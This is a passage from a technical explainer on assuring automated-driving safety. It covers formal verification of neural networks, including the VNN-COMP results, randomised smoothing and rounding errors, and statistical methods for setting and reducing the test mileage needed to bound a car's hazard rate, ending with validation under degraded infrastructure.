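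The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost, and the tools read properties in a common language, VNN-LIB. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without branching, solved 46%.

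The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier, 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
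| YOLO, a reduced object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The total of 94% gives too favorable a picture, because almost a third of all problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and the winner solved all of these. Those who propose a benchmark also choose its difficulty, often by removing problems that are too easy, so the share solved does not estimate how many properties of an ordinary network can be proved. Difficulty also depends on more than network size. The tools could handle VGGNet-16 partly because some of its problems change only a single pixel, while the much smaller transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

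The YOLO benchmark comes closest to the pedestrian detector. For each picture, the verifier has to show that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object after any small change to the pixels. Success on 66 of 72 problems is impressive, but the pictures measure only 52 × 52 pixels, and the benchmark replaces the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network. The detector was also made more robust through adversarial training, which uses altered images.

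The traffic sign networks were less suited to proof. The best of them classified 96% of German test images correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, which allowed each colour value to change by 1 to 15 units. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of the properties.

Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, with some loss of accuracy. A CIFAR-10 image classifier from one benchmark, trained this way for ε = 2/255, classified 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness at that ε for 66%. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57% and 35%.

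Eight of the 13 tools also gave wrong answers, counting invalid counterexamples as wrong. Agate gave 955 because a late programming error made its counterexamples invalid. The other seven gave 180 in total, including 94 from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum. The winner gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Other errors may have gone undetected, because when two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claimed proof unless the other tool supplies a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's proposers had already removed pictures for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received full points, but this does not show that the 77 additional proofs are correct.

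### Probabilistic certificates

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge for verifiers. Randomised smoothing avoids this limit by accepting a small chance of error. It only needs to run the network, so the network's size and internal structure do not matter.

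The method replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs f on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class. Suppose f would return "pedestrian" with a probability p above one half. Then g returns "pedestrian" for every image within the distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This works because a small shift of the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the probability of each class cannot change much. The distance here is Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

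For example, let σ be 0.25, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, and let f return "pedestrian" for all of 1,000 noisy copies. Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.62. In a picture of 64 × 128 pixels, this allows every colour value to change by about 1/255. If only one colour value changes, it can change by up to about 0.62, which is less than the full range. Ten times as many copies, all with the same result, would raise R only to 0.80.

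The certificate applies to g, so the car has to run g. At ten images per second and 1,000 copies of each image, the network has to run 10,000 times per second. Developers can use fewer copies, but this shrinks the guaranteed distance.

Two competition tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, offer a different probabilistic guarantee, based on conformal inference. They run the network on inputs sampled from the region and derive bounds that should hold for a stated share of further inputs sampled the same way. The method scales to larger networks and regions but, like a sampled robustness test, allows some inputs in the region to violate the bounds.

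### Proofs about a moving vehicle

Each of these proofs concerns a single run of the network. Closed-loop verification combines the network with a mathematical model of the vehicle and follows every state the two can reach together.

Suppose a small network controls a car's brakes and takes as inputs the car's speed and the gap to a standing pedestrian. The gap starts between 20 and 21 metres, and the speed starts between 10 and 10.5 metres per second (all numbers are invented).

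1. A verifier proves that the network commands a deceleration between 6 and 7 m/s² for every state in this region.
2. The equations of motion give all states that the car can reach half a second later. The gap is then between 15.5 and 16.9 metres, and the speed between 6.5 and 7.5 metres per second.
3. The verifier examines the network again on the new region, and the process repeats until the car stands still.

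If the commands stay between 6 and 7 m/s² throughout, the car stops at least 10.8 metres from the pedestrian, whichever state it starts from.

The regions tend to grow because each step adds the uncertainty of the network's output to that of the state. In the example, the range of possible gaps doubles from 1 to 2 metres within a second. The region also includes combinations that cannot occur, such as the smallest gap with the lowest speed. The car that has come closest braked least, so it has the highest speed. Over many steps, these impossible states can prevent a proof even if the system is safe. The tool CORA therefore describes regions with zonotopes, which are more flexible shapes than boxes and can represent that a small gap goes with a high speed. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, from a 2024 friendly competition for such systems, covers five tools and 12 benchmark problems and reports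 speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year.

Engineers can look for a Lyapunov function instead of following the vehicle step by step. This function assigns a value to every state and decreases whenever the system moves. If the value decreases throughout the region, the system has to settle down, however long it runs. One VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark concerned a Lyapunov function for a simplified model of a four-rotor drone. The winner proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12.

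Either way, the result applies to the real system only as far as the model matches it. In the drone benchmark, another neural network approximates the drone's motion, and nobody has proved that the approximation matches a real drone. The braking example assumes that the network receives the correct gap and speed. A proof based on these inputs does not cover the case where the pedestrian detector has missed the person.

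### From pixels to meaningful properties

Including the detector in the proof brings back the problem that nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Local robustness avoids this problem by comparing the network's output on neighbouring images with its output on an existing image. If the detector misses the person in the existing image, a proof of robustness shows only that it also misses them in all the neighbouring images.

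The regions also match variation on the road poorly. If a person in a pale coat moves one pixel to the side in front of a dark wall, the colour values along the outline change by far more than 1/255, so the next real image of the same person will usually lie outside the proved region. For the same reason, the share of test images with a robustness proof can't serve as a success rate in a risk calculation. It measures sensitivity to small disturbances, which is useful for comparing versions of a network.

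Some researchers have replaced pixel distance with physical changes. The MetaRoom benchmark, for example, covers small camera movements around an indoor object. Its input region is bounded by the smallest and largest value that each pixel takes during the movement. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties and found six counterexamples. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees to either side. Covering one degree of rotation would take 2,000 such proofs for a single picture.

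Putting a generative network in front of the network under test lets a verifier cover larger changes to an image. The generator turns a few numbers into an image, and the verifier treats the two networks as one, so the input region has only a few dimensions. One benchmark uses this method for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other. Another generator draws handwritten digits with different slants, and six tools solved all 72 problems that use it.

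This is the most promising approach for a pedestrian detector, because a region could then mean "any position of the sun between these two angles". However, the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. If the generator learned from images without low sun, even a proof for its whole input range does not cover low sun. Engineers have to test whether the generator is realistic, which raises the same problems as validating a simulator.

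Properties can also express an engineering rule without a generator when the inputs are already meaningful. Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties require the estimate to change in the expected direction when the sensor readings change. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in this set and found 17 counterexamples. Since 2026, VNN-LIB has also supported properties that compare two runs of a network. A new benchmark contains 50 such properties, which test monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks. Five tools found counterexamples, and four of those tools found them for all 50 properties. A network can therefore satisfy one set of formal requirements but violate another that nobody had written down before.

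### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. A computer that keeps three significant digits would calculate 1000 + 4 − 1000 as 0, because it rounds 1004 to 1000, but 1000 − 1000 + 4 as 4. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together.

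Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as x / (1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, x = 15 gives 0.9375, while a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller result, 0.93749994. A correct proof of monotonicity over the real numbers would therefore not hold for the program.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network, which has no rounding error, and still be wrong about the deployed one. They also built malicious networks to exploit this gap, and every verifier they tested failed on at least some of them. In an ordinary detector, rounding is more likely to matter where an output is very close to its limit. Developers can reduce that danger by proving a stricter limit than they need, if they can bound the rounding error.

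The competition has faced the same issue. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its outputs meet the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result against another tool's proof.

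Verifying the program code itself would remove the gap, but the tools for this are not ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, each containing all or part of a neural network. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. Controlling the deployment is more practical. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds remain valid if the deployed network always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order, precision and rounding exactly. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) proposes quantized networks, whose simpler number format avoids floating-point errors. In either case, engineers have to verify the compressed version that runs in the car.

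Errors in the verifier need a different remedy. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare report of "proved" offers nothing to check, so some verifiers can write a proof certificate. In the example above, the certificate would first record the split into a ≥ b and a < b. For the first case, it would list the constraints a ≤ 1 and b ≥ 0 and the assumed violation a − b > 1.5. Subtracting the second constraint from the first gives a − b ≤ 1, which contradicts the assumption. Farkas' lemma guarantees that any contradictory set of linear constraints can produce such a contradiction by multiplication and addition alone. A checker therefore only has to confirm that the cases are complete and repeat some simple arithmetic.

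The checker is a much smaller program than the verifier, so its correctness is easier to prove. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved it sound (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). Connecting network proofs to larger mathematical proofs about a whole system is harder. Daggitt (2026) warns that even writing a network in an interactive theorem prover may crash the prover, since small networks can have tens of millions of parameters.

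Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for reported successes as a longer-term goal of the competition. Until verifiers routinely supply these proofs, developers who rely on a verification result should repeat the verification with a second, independently written tool.

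## How much testing does it take to bound the residual risk?

A formal proof covers a specified region of inputs. But the rate at which a car injures people depends on everything it meets on the road, so engineers must estimate that rate from a sample of driving. ISO 21448 gives an example of calculating the sample size (the validation target) from the acceptance criterion.

Suppose that hazardous events happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate R per kilometre. Divide a test distance τ into n short stretches, each with an event probability of Rτ/n. The probability that no stretch contains an event is (1 − Rτ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−Rτ) as the stretches get shorter. The number of events in the whole test then follows a Poisson distribution with mean Rτ. A car whose rate is just above the accepted rate A will get through the test by luck with a probability of about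 e^(−Aτ), and a worse car will do so less often. If this probability may be at most α, the significance level, the car has to drive at least

τ = −ln(α) / A

without an event. For an accepted rate of one event per million kilometres and α = 5%, which means 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.0 and the target is 3.0 million kilometres.

A team can also decide before the test to allow one event. With λ = Aτ, the probability of at most one event is e^(−λ)(1 + λ). This falls to 5% at λ = 4.74, so the target rises to 4.7 million kilometres. The table shows that good cars are more likely to pass this longer test. In every row, a car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

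| Events allowed | Distance, million km | Chance of passing for a car twice as good as required | Chance for a car ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 57% | 99.9% |

The shortest test therefore rejects more than three quarters of the cars that are twice as good as they need to be. Developers who plan to use it have to build a car far better than the criterion requires or expect to fail the test.

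The target distance also depends on the confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 prescribes no level and uses 67% in its example, which would reduce the target to 1.1 million kilometres. At 99% it would be 4.6 million.

Testing to 95% confidence means that an unacceptable car would pass at most 5% of the time. The probability that a car that has passed is safe also depends on how good the candidates were, so it can be well below 95%. Suppose that 100 car designs take the shortest test, of which 95 are exactly at the limit of what is acceptable and five are ten times better (invented figures). On average, 4.75 of the borderline designs and 3.7 of the better ones pass, so most of the designs that pass are borderline.

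### Why a failed test cannot be extended

If a team extends a test after an event and reports 95% confidence based on the final stage alone, it overstates the confidence that the whole procedure provides. Suppose the team plans to drive 3.0 million kilometres without an event, but one occurs, so it continues to 4.7 million and applies the rule that allows one event. A car whose true event rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass. It passes the first stage with a probability of 5%. It has exactly one event in the first stage with a probability of 15%, and in that case completes the remaining 1.7 million kilometres without another with a probability of 17%. This adds 2.6 percentage points, for a total of 7.6%. If the team is also willing to continue to 6.3 million kilometres after a second event, the total is 9.4%, and it rises with each further extension.

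The team could have planned from the start to drive 4.7 million kilometres and allow one event, but it was wrong to choose that rule only after seeing the result.

### Driving enough to match human drivers

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to US road deaths. Crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fully automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take them about 12.5 years. If the plan allowed for one death and one occurred, they would have to drive 435 million miles, which would take 20 years.

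Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20% would require observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers also takes very long if the difference is small. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles before the upper confidence limit could be expected to fall below the human rate.

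Injuries and crashes are common enough to test for. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a car that drove 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would match them. Real cars will have some of both, so these distances are minimums, but a developer can drive several times as far.

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same for the whole test, but nobody would leave a test fleet's software unchanged for 12.5 years. Driving alone therefore cannot bound the rate of deaths before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that an accurate measurement might have to wait until large numbers of automated vehicles are on the roads. The public would then bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

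### What driverless fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had the largest published record. By 2015, its cars had driven 1.3 million miles in automated mode with a safety driver and had been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Human drivers would have caused one reported injury on average over that distance, so the record was too short to compare injury rates.

Later fleets have driven without anyone at the wheel. The longest published record belongs to Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project and runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, counted insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found two bodily injury claims, compared with 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance.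 The Poisson calculation used in the table gives an upper limit of 6.3 expected claims at 95% confidence, which is less than a quarter of the human figure. The count leaves out most crashes that were somebody else's fault, because it covers only liability claims.

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes by the company's fleet over 56.7 million miles with human crash rates for the same cities and types of road. The fleet had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction, 96% (confidence interval 87% to 99%), was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The researchers chose these outcomes, which did not include deaths, because the fleet had driven enough miles to test them.

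By September 2025 Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would only bound the death rate at 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the US average for 2013. The published comparisons can therefore bound the rate of injuries, including serious ones, but not deaths. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, or 435 million with one, to bound its death rate at the national average. City streets have lower speeds and a different mix of road users, so the appropriate limit may be stricter.

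The human figures are uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. Their adjustment for this raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. If an operator has to report every minor crash, comparing its reports with police records would make its crash rate look about twice as high relative to human drivers as it is. The problem is smaller for serious injuries, because few go unreported.

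These results also cover only one company's cars in the places where they drove, and the fleet's software changed many times during that driving. Another manufacturer can't use them as evidence for its own pedestrian detector. The results show that a driverless system can injure fewer people than human drivers do, but a developer who wants to release a new system still needs other evidence.

### Ten ways to test less

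Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten methods that might reduce the distance, although they do not formally count the fourth, lowering the required certainty, because they found nobody who proposes it as a method.

| Approach | How it reduces testing | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the acceptance criterion | Allows for hazardous behaviour that injures nobody | The probabilities of exposure, loss of control and severe harm are correct for this system |
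| Decomposing the hazardous behaviour | Counts a more frequent event that precedes it | The share of these events that become hazardous is known |
| Redundancy | Tests each channel against a looser limit | The channels fail independently, or a model covers their dependence |
| Lowering the certainty | Accepts a higher chance of passing a bad car | Someone can justify the additional doubt |
| Sequential testing | Evaluates the result continuously and stops when it is clear | Both rates that the test compares are at least as strict as the criterion |
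| Bayesian statistics | Counts earlier knowledge as evidence | The earlier knowledge applies to the new system |
| High-yield routes | Seeks out conditions that provoke failures | The team knows how much rarer those conditions are in normal use |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses to collisions | Both belong to the same statistical pattern |
| Virtual field testing | Replays old recordings through new software | The recordings match what the new sensors would have delivered |
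| Scenario-based testing | Replaces distance with selected scenarios | The list is complete, and behaviour changes smoothly between tested values |

The first three rely on the kind of division already described for test goals. The second can greatly reduce the test distance, but only with data from elsewhere. Suppose an emergency brake is allowed to brake without cause once per million kilometres, and one in 100 of its false collision predictions leads to actual braking (invented figures). The car is then allowed one false prediction per 10,000 kilometres, and a test of 30,000 kilometres without one would be enough. But the team also has to confirm the figure of one in 100, which takes about 300 false predictions without braking. At one per 10,000 kilometres, collecting these takes 3 million kilometres, which cancels the saving. Betschinske and colleagues discuss using recordings from older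 vehicles for this step. The team would have to show that the new system's false predictions on the old recordings resemble those it makes on its own recordings.

#### Sequential and Bayesian tests

A sequential test permits the continuous checking that invalidates an ordinary test. Wald's version, from the 1940s, compares how well two rates explain the data so far. Suppose that the limit is one event per million kilometres, that a good car has a tenth of this rate, and that both kinds of wrong decision may occur 5% of the time. After k events in d million kilometres, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

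0.9 d − 2.3 k.

The car passes when this value reaches 2.94 and fails when it falls to −2.94. Without an event it passes after 3.3 million kilometres, slightly later than in the ordinary test. An event, which would end the ordinary test, only adds 2.6 million kilometres to the distance needed to pass. The car fails if two events occur within the first 1.8 million kilometres. The main benefit is that a good car does not have to start again after one unlucky event. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a published application of the method to driver assistance that compared the limit with a worse rate instead of a better one. This shortened the distances but removed the cap on the chance of passing an unacceptable car.

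In Bayesian statistics, a team starts with a probability distribution for the unknown event rate, the prior, and updates it with the test result. With a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, the team needs the same 3.0 million kilometres without an event as before. With Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians also regard as uninformative but which gives more weight to rates near zero, 1.9 million are enough. That is over a third less driving for the same car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for including earlier knowledge.

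Results from a previous model could reduce the testing still needed. If a team counted in full the 2 million kilometres that the previous model completed without an event, it would need only 1 million more. Counting earlier results in full is reasonable for a brake pump that has not changed, but not for a retrained detector.

#### Near misses, selected routes and scenarios

Extreme value analysis estimates the collision rate from close calls, so it can be applied to a test that ends without a collision. Engineers record a measure such as the shortest time to collision in each encounter, fit a distribution to the most extreme values, and extrapolate it to the point of impact. In work the review describes, Åsljung and colleagues used this method to estimate collision rates for human driving. Their estimates agreed with accident statistics and required far less driving than the zero-event test,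 but depended strongly on which measure of closeness they used.

A learned function can also fail to detect something entirely, and the method suits such failures much less well than those that develop gradually. Most near misses of the example car come from braking a little late for a person it has detected. If it never detects people in a certain kind of clothing, it does not brake for them at all, and the distribution of late braking contains no information about how often that happens.

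A high-yield route takes the car where failures are likely. If low sun accounts for 2% of normal encounters but 40% of those on the test route, each failure in low sun should count as 0.05 of a failure in the estimate. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Simulation studies often use it, but Betschinske and colleagues found no field test that did. A route differs from normal driving in many ways at once, and measuring all these differences may take as much driving as the method was meant to save. It is safe to leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be switched off.

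Virtual field testing is already routine for software changes, but if the camera or its position changes, the old recordings no longer show what the camera would record. One supplier announced in 2021 that it could convert recordings from one set of sensors to another, but it published no details that would let others check this.

Scenario-based testing has the most support among researchers. In a method by de Gelder and colleagues, engineers list the scenarios in the ODD, estimate how many times per hour each occurs, and simulate the system's response. They then add up the expected failures per hour and can compare the total with the acceptance criterion. The total omits failures in any scenario missing from the list, and Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for how complete a list must be. They also cite evidence that behaviour does not always change smoothly between tested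 values.

They conclude that none of the ten can fully replace field testing. Even scenario-based testing depends on it, because the scenario frequencies and the completeness check come from real driving. They acknowledge that the ratings behind this conclusion are their own judgement. But Continental, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, funded and took part in the work, and would have gained from the opposite result.

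### Weighting failures by how often they matter

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turn the reweighting of test results into a general method. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Here λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that an input received in use falls into that cell. The set of all Opᵢ is the operational profile. The result λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input.

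The pedestrian detector from the earlier example missed 12 per 1,000 people in low sun and 0.5 per 1,000 in daylight. It just met the overall limit of 1 per 1,000 when low sun accounted for 2% of encounters and daylight for 80%. If the manufacturer sells the car in a region where low sun accounts for 6% and daylight for 76%, the average rises to 1.46 and exceeds the limit, even though the network and its test results haven't changed.

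Dong and colleagues demonstrate the full method on a task posed by the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier assigns each point in a square to one of two classes.

1. They measure the smallest distance between two points of different classes, 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller, which gives 250 × 250 of them. Each cell should then have only one correct class.
2. They estimate the operational profile from the density of the data points.
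3. They draw random inputs in each cell and count how many the network misclassifies.
4. They multiply and add the results, and carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to the total.

The unweighted average over all cells was 0.30%. The weighted average was higher, at 0.49%, because most errors lay near the border between the classes, where inputs were also frequent. However, the network misclassified 1.8% of the ordinary test set. If the data represent use, as the method assumes, the test error estimates the same quantity as the weighted average, so the nearly fourfold difference needs an explanation.

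One likely contributor is that, in cells with no data, the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct, so a cell where the network is consistently wrong counts as reliable. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such cells exist, and suggest having people label more of the inputs.

Images have too many dimensions for a complete grid. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with a second neural network, estimate the profile in this smaller space, and examine a random selection of cells. In trials of traffic-sign recognition on a small ground robot, they found that training against adversarial examples can reduce overall reliability. The training made the network more robust around each image, but the network's average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81.

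The method rests on seven stated assumptions. Besides those already mentioned, inputs must be evenly spread within each cell, the errors of the different estimates must be independent, and for images the choice of cells must be the main source of uncertainty. The method's narrow confidence limits are valid only if all seven assumptions hold. It is most useful for finding which conditions contribute most to the failure rate, and as a reminder to measure the profile.

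### BMW's estimate for a Level 3 car

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The framework combines several of the ten approaches. It models how each component fails, how these failures combine, and how often traffic exposes them. The paper's numbers are illustrative, not BMW's results.

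One example concerns three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar. The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (encounters + 2),

which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. This is the average of the Bayesian distribution after a flat prior, and it avoids the claim that a sensor without observed failures never fails. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the complete system as a black box would take around 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

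For the sensor without failures, the average is 0.1%, which is less cautious than the 95% confidence limit of 0.3%. Whether the sensors fail independently matters much more. Werling and colleagues themselves point out that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Suppose that both miss an object for this reason in one encounter in 2,000 (an invented figure). With two of the three sensors missing the object, the car does not brake, and the failure probability is more than 45 times the estimate. The test would probably not reveal this, because a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 61% chance of containing no such case, and the individual miss rates would look much the same. The 1,000 encounters alone therefore cannot justify the hundredfold reduction in testing, which depends on an engineering argument about how the sensors work.

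#### Finding the shared causes

BMW's framework is meant to identify such causes before it calculates the risk. Experts list conditions that might affect each sensor, and test drivers vary them in planned experiments on a track. Werling and colleagues compare two test plans for a sensor that must detect another car protruding into the lane. The conditions are how far the other car protrudes, its angle, the speed of the test car, and rain.

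The first plan changes one condition at a time and takes 100 runs. It shows that protrusion and speed have an effect. The second plan runs all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, which takes 96 runs. It also shows that the angle matters, but only at high speed. The first plan could not have shown this because it changes the angle only while the car is slow. The second plan's estimates are also about a third more precise.

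Engineers then connect the conditions, the sensor errors and the consequences in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables whose arrows point to it. Rain, for example, can shorten the detection distance and lengthen the braking distance. A model that treated these distances as independent would underestimate how often late detections happen on slippery roads.

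A computer draws random values for all variables, calculates whether the car would stop in time and how badly a collision would injure someone, and repeats this many times. In the blocked-lane example, 100,000 repetitions give a probability of 5.6 in 100,000 for a severe or fatal injury per encounter. At 0.02 encounters per hour, that is 1.1 such injuries per million hours. Human drivers in the example cause 0.15 per million hours across all situations, so this scenario alone produces more than seven times the total limit.

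An analysis of the simulated collisions shows that the car's speed contributes most to them. Since the blocked lane typically results from congestion in the next lane, the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. The method helps them choose such a change even where the absolute risk figure is uncertain, whereas a field test that ended with a collision would have revealed the failure but much less about which change would help. The statistical interval around the risk figure, about 20% either way, accounts for the number of repetitions but not for possible errors in the network of causes.

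Werling and colleagues report that the system performs within the expected range when customers use it. They publish no mileage or accident figures that would let others compare the predicted risk with the actual risk. That comparison would be the best test of the framework.

### When the assumptions fail

The target of 3.0 million kilometres also depends on assumptions, and each can fail without leaving a trace in the test record.

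Events may not be independent. Suppose a car causes one hazardous event per million kilometres on average, but the events come in groups of five because a test fleet drives the same street on several evenings with the sun in the same position. A group then occurs once per 5 million kilometres on average. The probability of driving 3.0 million kilometres without encountering a group is e^(−0.6), or 55%, so a car at the limit passes more often than not. The fleet would have to drive 15 million kilometres to bring this probability back to 5%. Spreading the distance over many streets, seasons and drivers helps more than adding distance on the same ones.

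The rate can vary with conditions, for example between summer and winter, provided that the test has the same mix of conditions as later use. Suppose a car causes 0.4 events per million kilometres in summer and 1.6 in winter, which puts its yearly average exactly at the limit. If the whole test takes place in summer, the car passes with a probability of 30%. No formula can correct for conditions that are absent from the route, and kinds of situation that nobody has yet met need a separate estimate.

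The system also has to stay the same throughout the test. Suppose version 7 of the pedestrian detector drives 2 million kilometres without an event, and the developers then retrain it. Version 8 drives another million, also without an event, and the team reports 3.0 million. If the retraining raised the event rate to 1.5 per million kilometres, well above the limit, version 8 would still have a 22% chance of driving its million kilometres without an event. Over the full 3.0 million, that chance would be 1%.

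## How is behaviour with degraded infrastructure validated?

An automated car relies on many external aids that its manufacturer does not control, and each can be absent, wrong, late or intermittent. A fire in one electrical substation can cut power to hundreds of traffic signals at once, but mileage calculations treat hazardous events as independent.

| External aid | Absent | Wrong | Late | Intermittent |
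|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Dark after a power cut | A lamp head faces the wrong lane | Timing sent by radio lags behind the lamps | A loose contact makes a lamp flicker |
| Signs | Stolen or overgrown | Left standing after roadworks | Put up after the roadworks begin | An electronic sign sometimes goes blank |
| Lane markings | Worn away | An old line remains beside the new one | Repainted weeks after the lane moved | Snow or wear hides some stretches |
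| Maps | A new road is missing | A lane has moved since the survey | An update arrives after the change | Downloads fail in some areas |
| Satellite positioning | No reception in a tunnel | Reflections off buildings shift the position | Slow to return after a tunnel | Reception comes and goes between tall buildings |
| Radio links | No coverage | A message meant for another junction | A busy network delays messages | The connection keeps dropping |
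| Remote staff | Nobody answers | Staff approve an unsafe crossing | Requests wait in a queue | The video feed freezes |

For most of these aids, wrong information is the hardest failure to notice, because an outdated map or a leftover sign looks like a valid one. For radio links, the hardest failure to notice is delay, unless every message carries a time stamp. For traffic signals, it can be a signal that has gone dark, because a detector trained on lit lamps outputs nothing there, as it would at a junction that never had a signal. The car can tell the two apart only if it recognises the dark housing or its map lists a signal there, so coping with one failed aid may depend on another aid working.

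### From dependency to test result

Engineers can work through each dependency in four steps, shown here for dark signals with invented numbers.

1. Identify the dependency. Engineers trace every input the car uses back to its source outside the car. For signals, the list includes the lamps, the map entry and any remote employee whom the car asks for confirmation.
2. Estimate how often the aid fails, and how many fail together. Suppose a city has 1,200 signals, each dark for four hours a year on average. If they fail separately, about one signal in 2,200 is dark at any moment. One 12-hour power cut a year that darkens a third of the city gives the same average, but then 400 signals are dark together.
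3. Inject the fault, which means causing it on purpose. To meet 3,000 dark signals by chance, test cars would have to pass 6.6 million signals. In a simulator or on a proving ground, testers can switch the signals off.
4. Check the response. The car has to detect the failure in time, change to a suitable degraded mode (such as treating the junction as a four-way stop), and stop safely if that mode isn't enough. It also has to behave correctly when the power returns.

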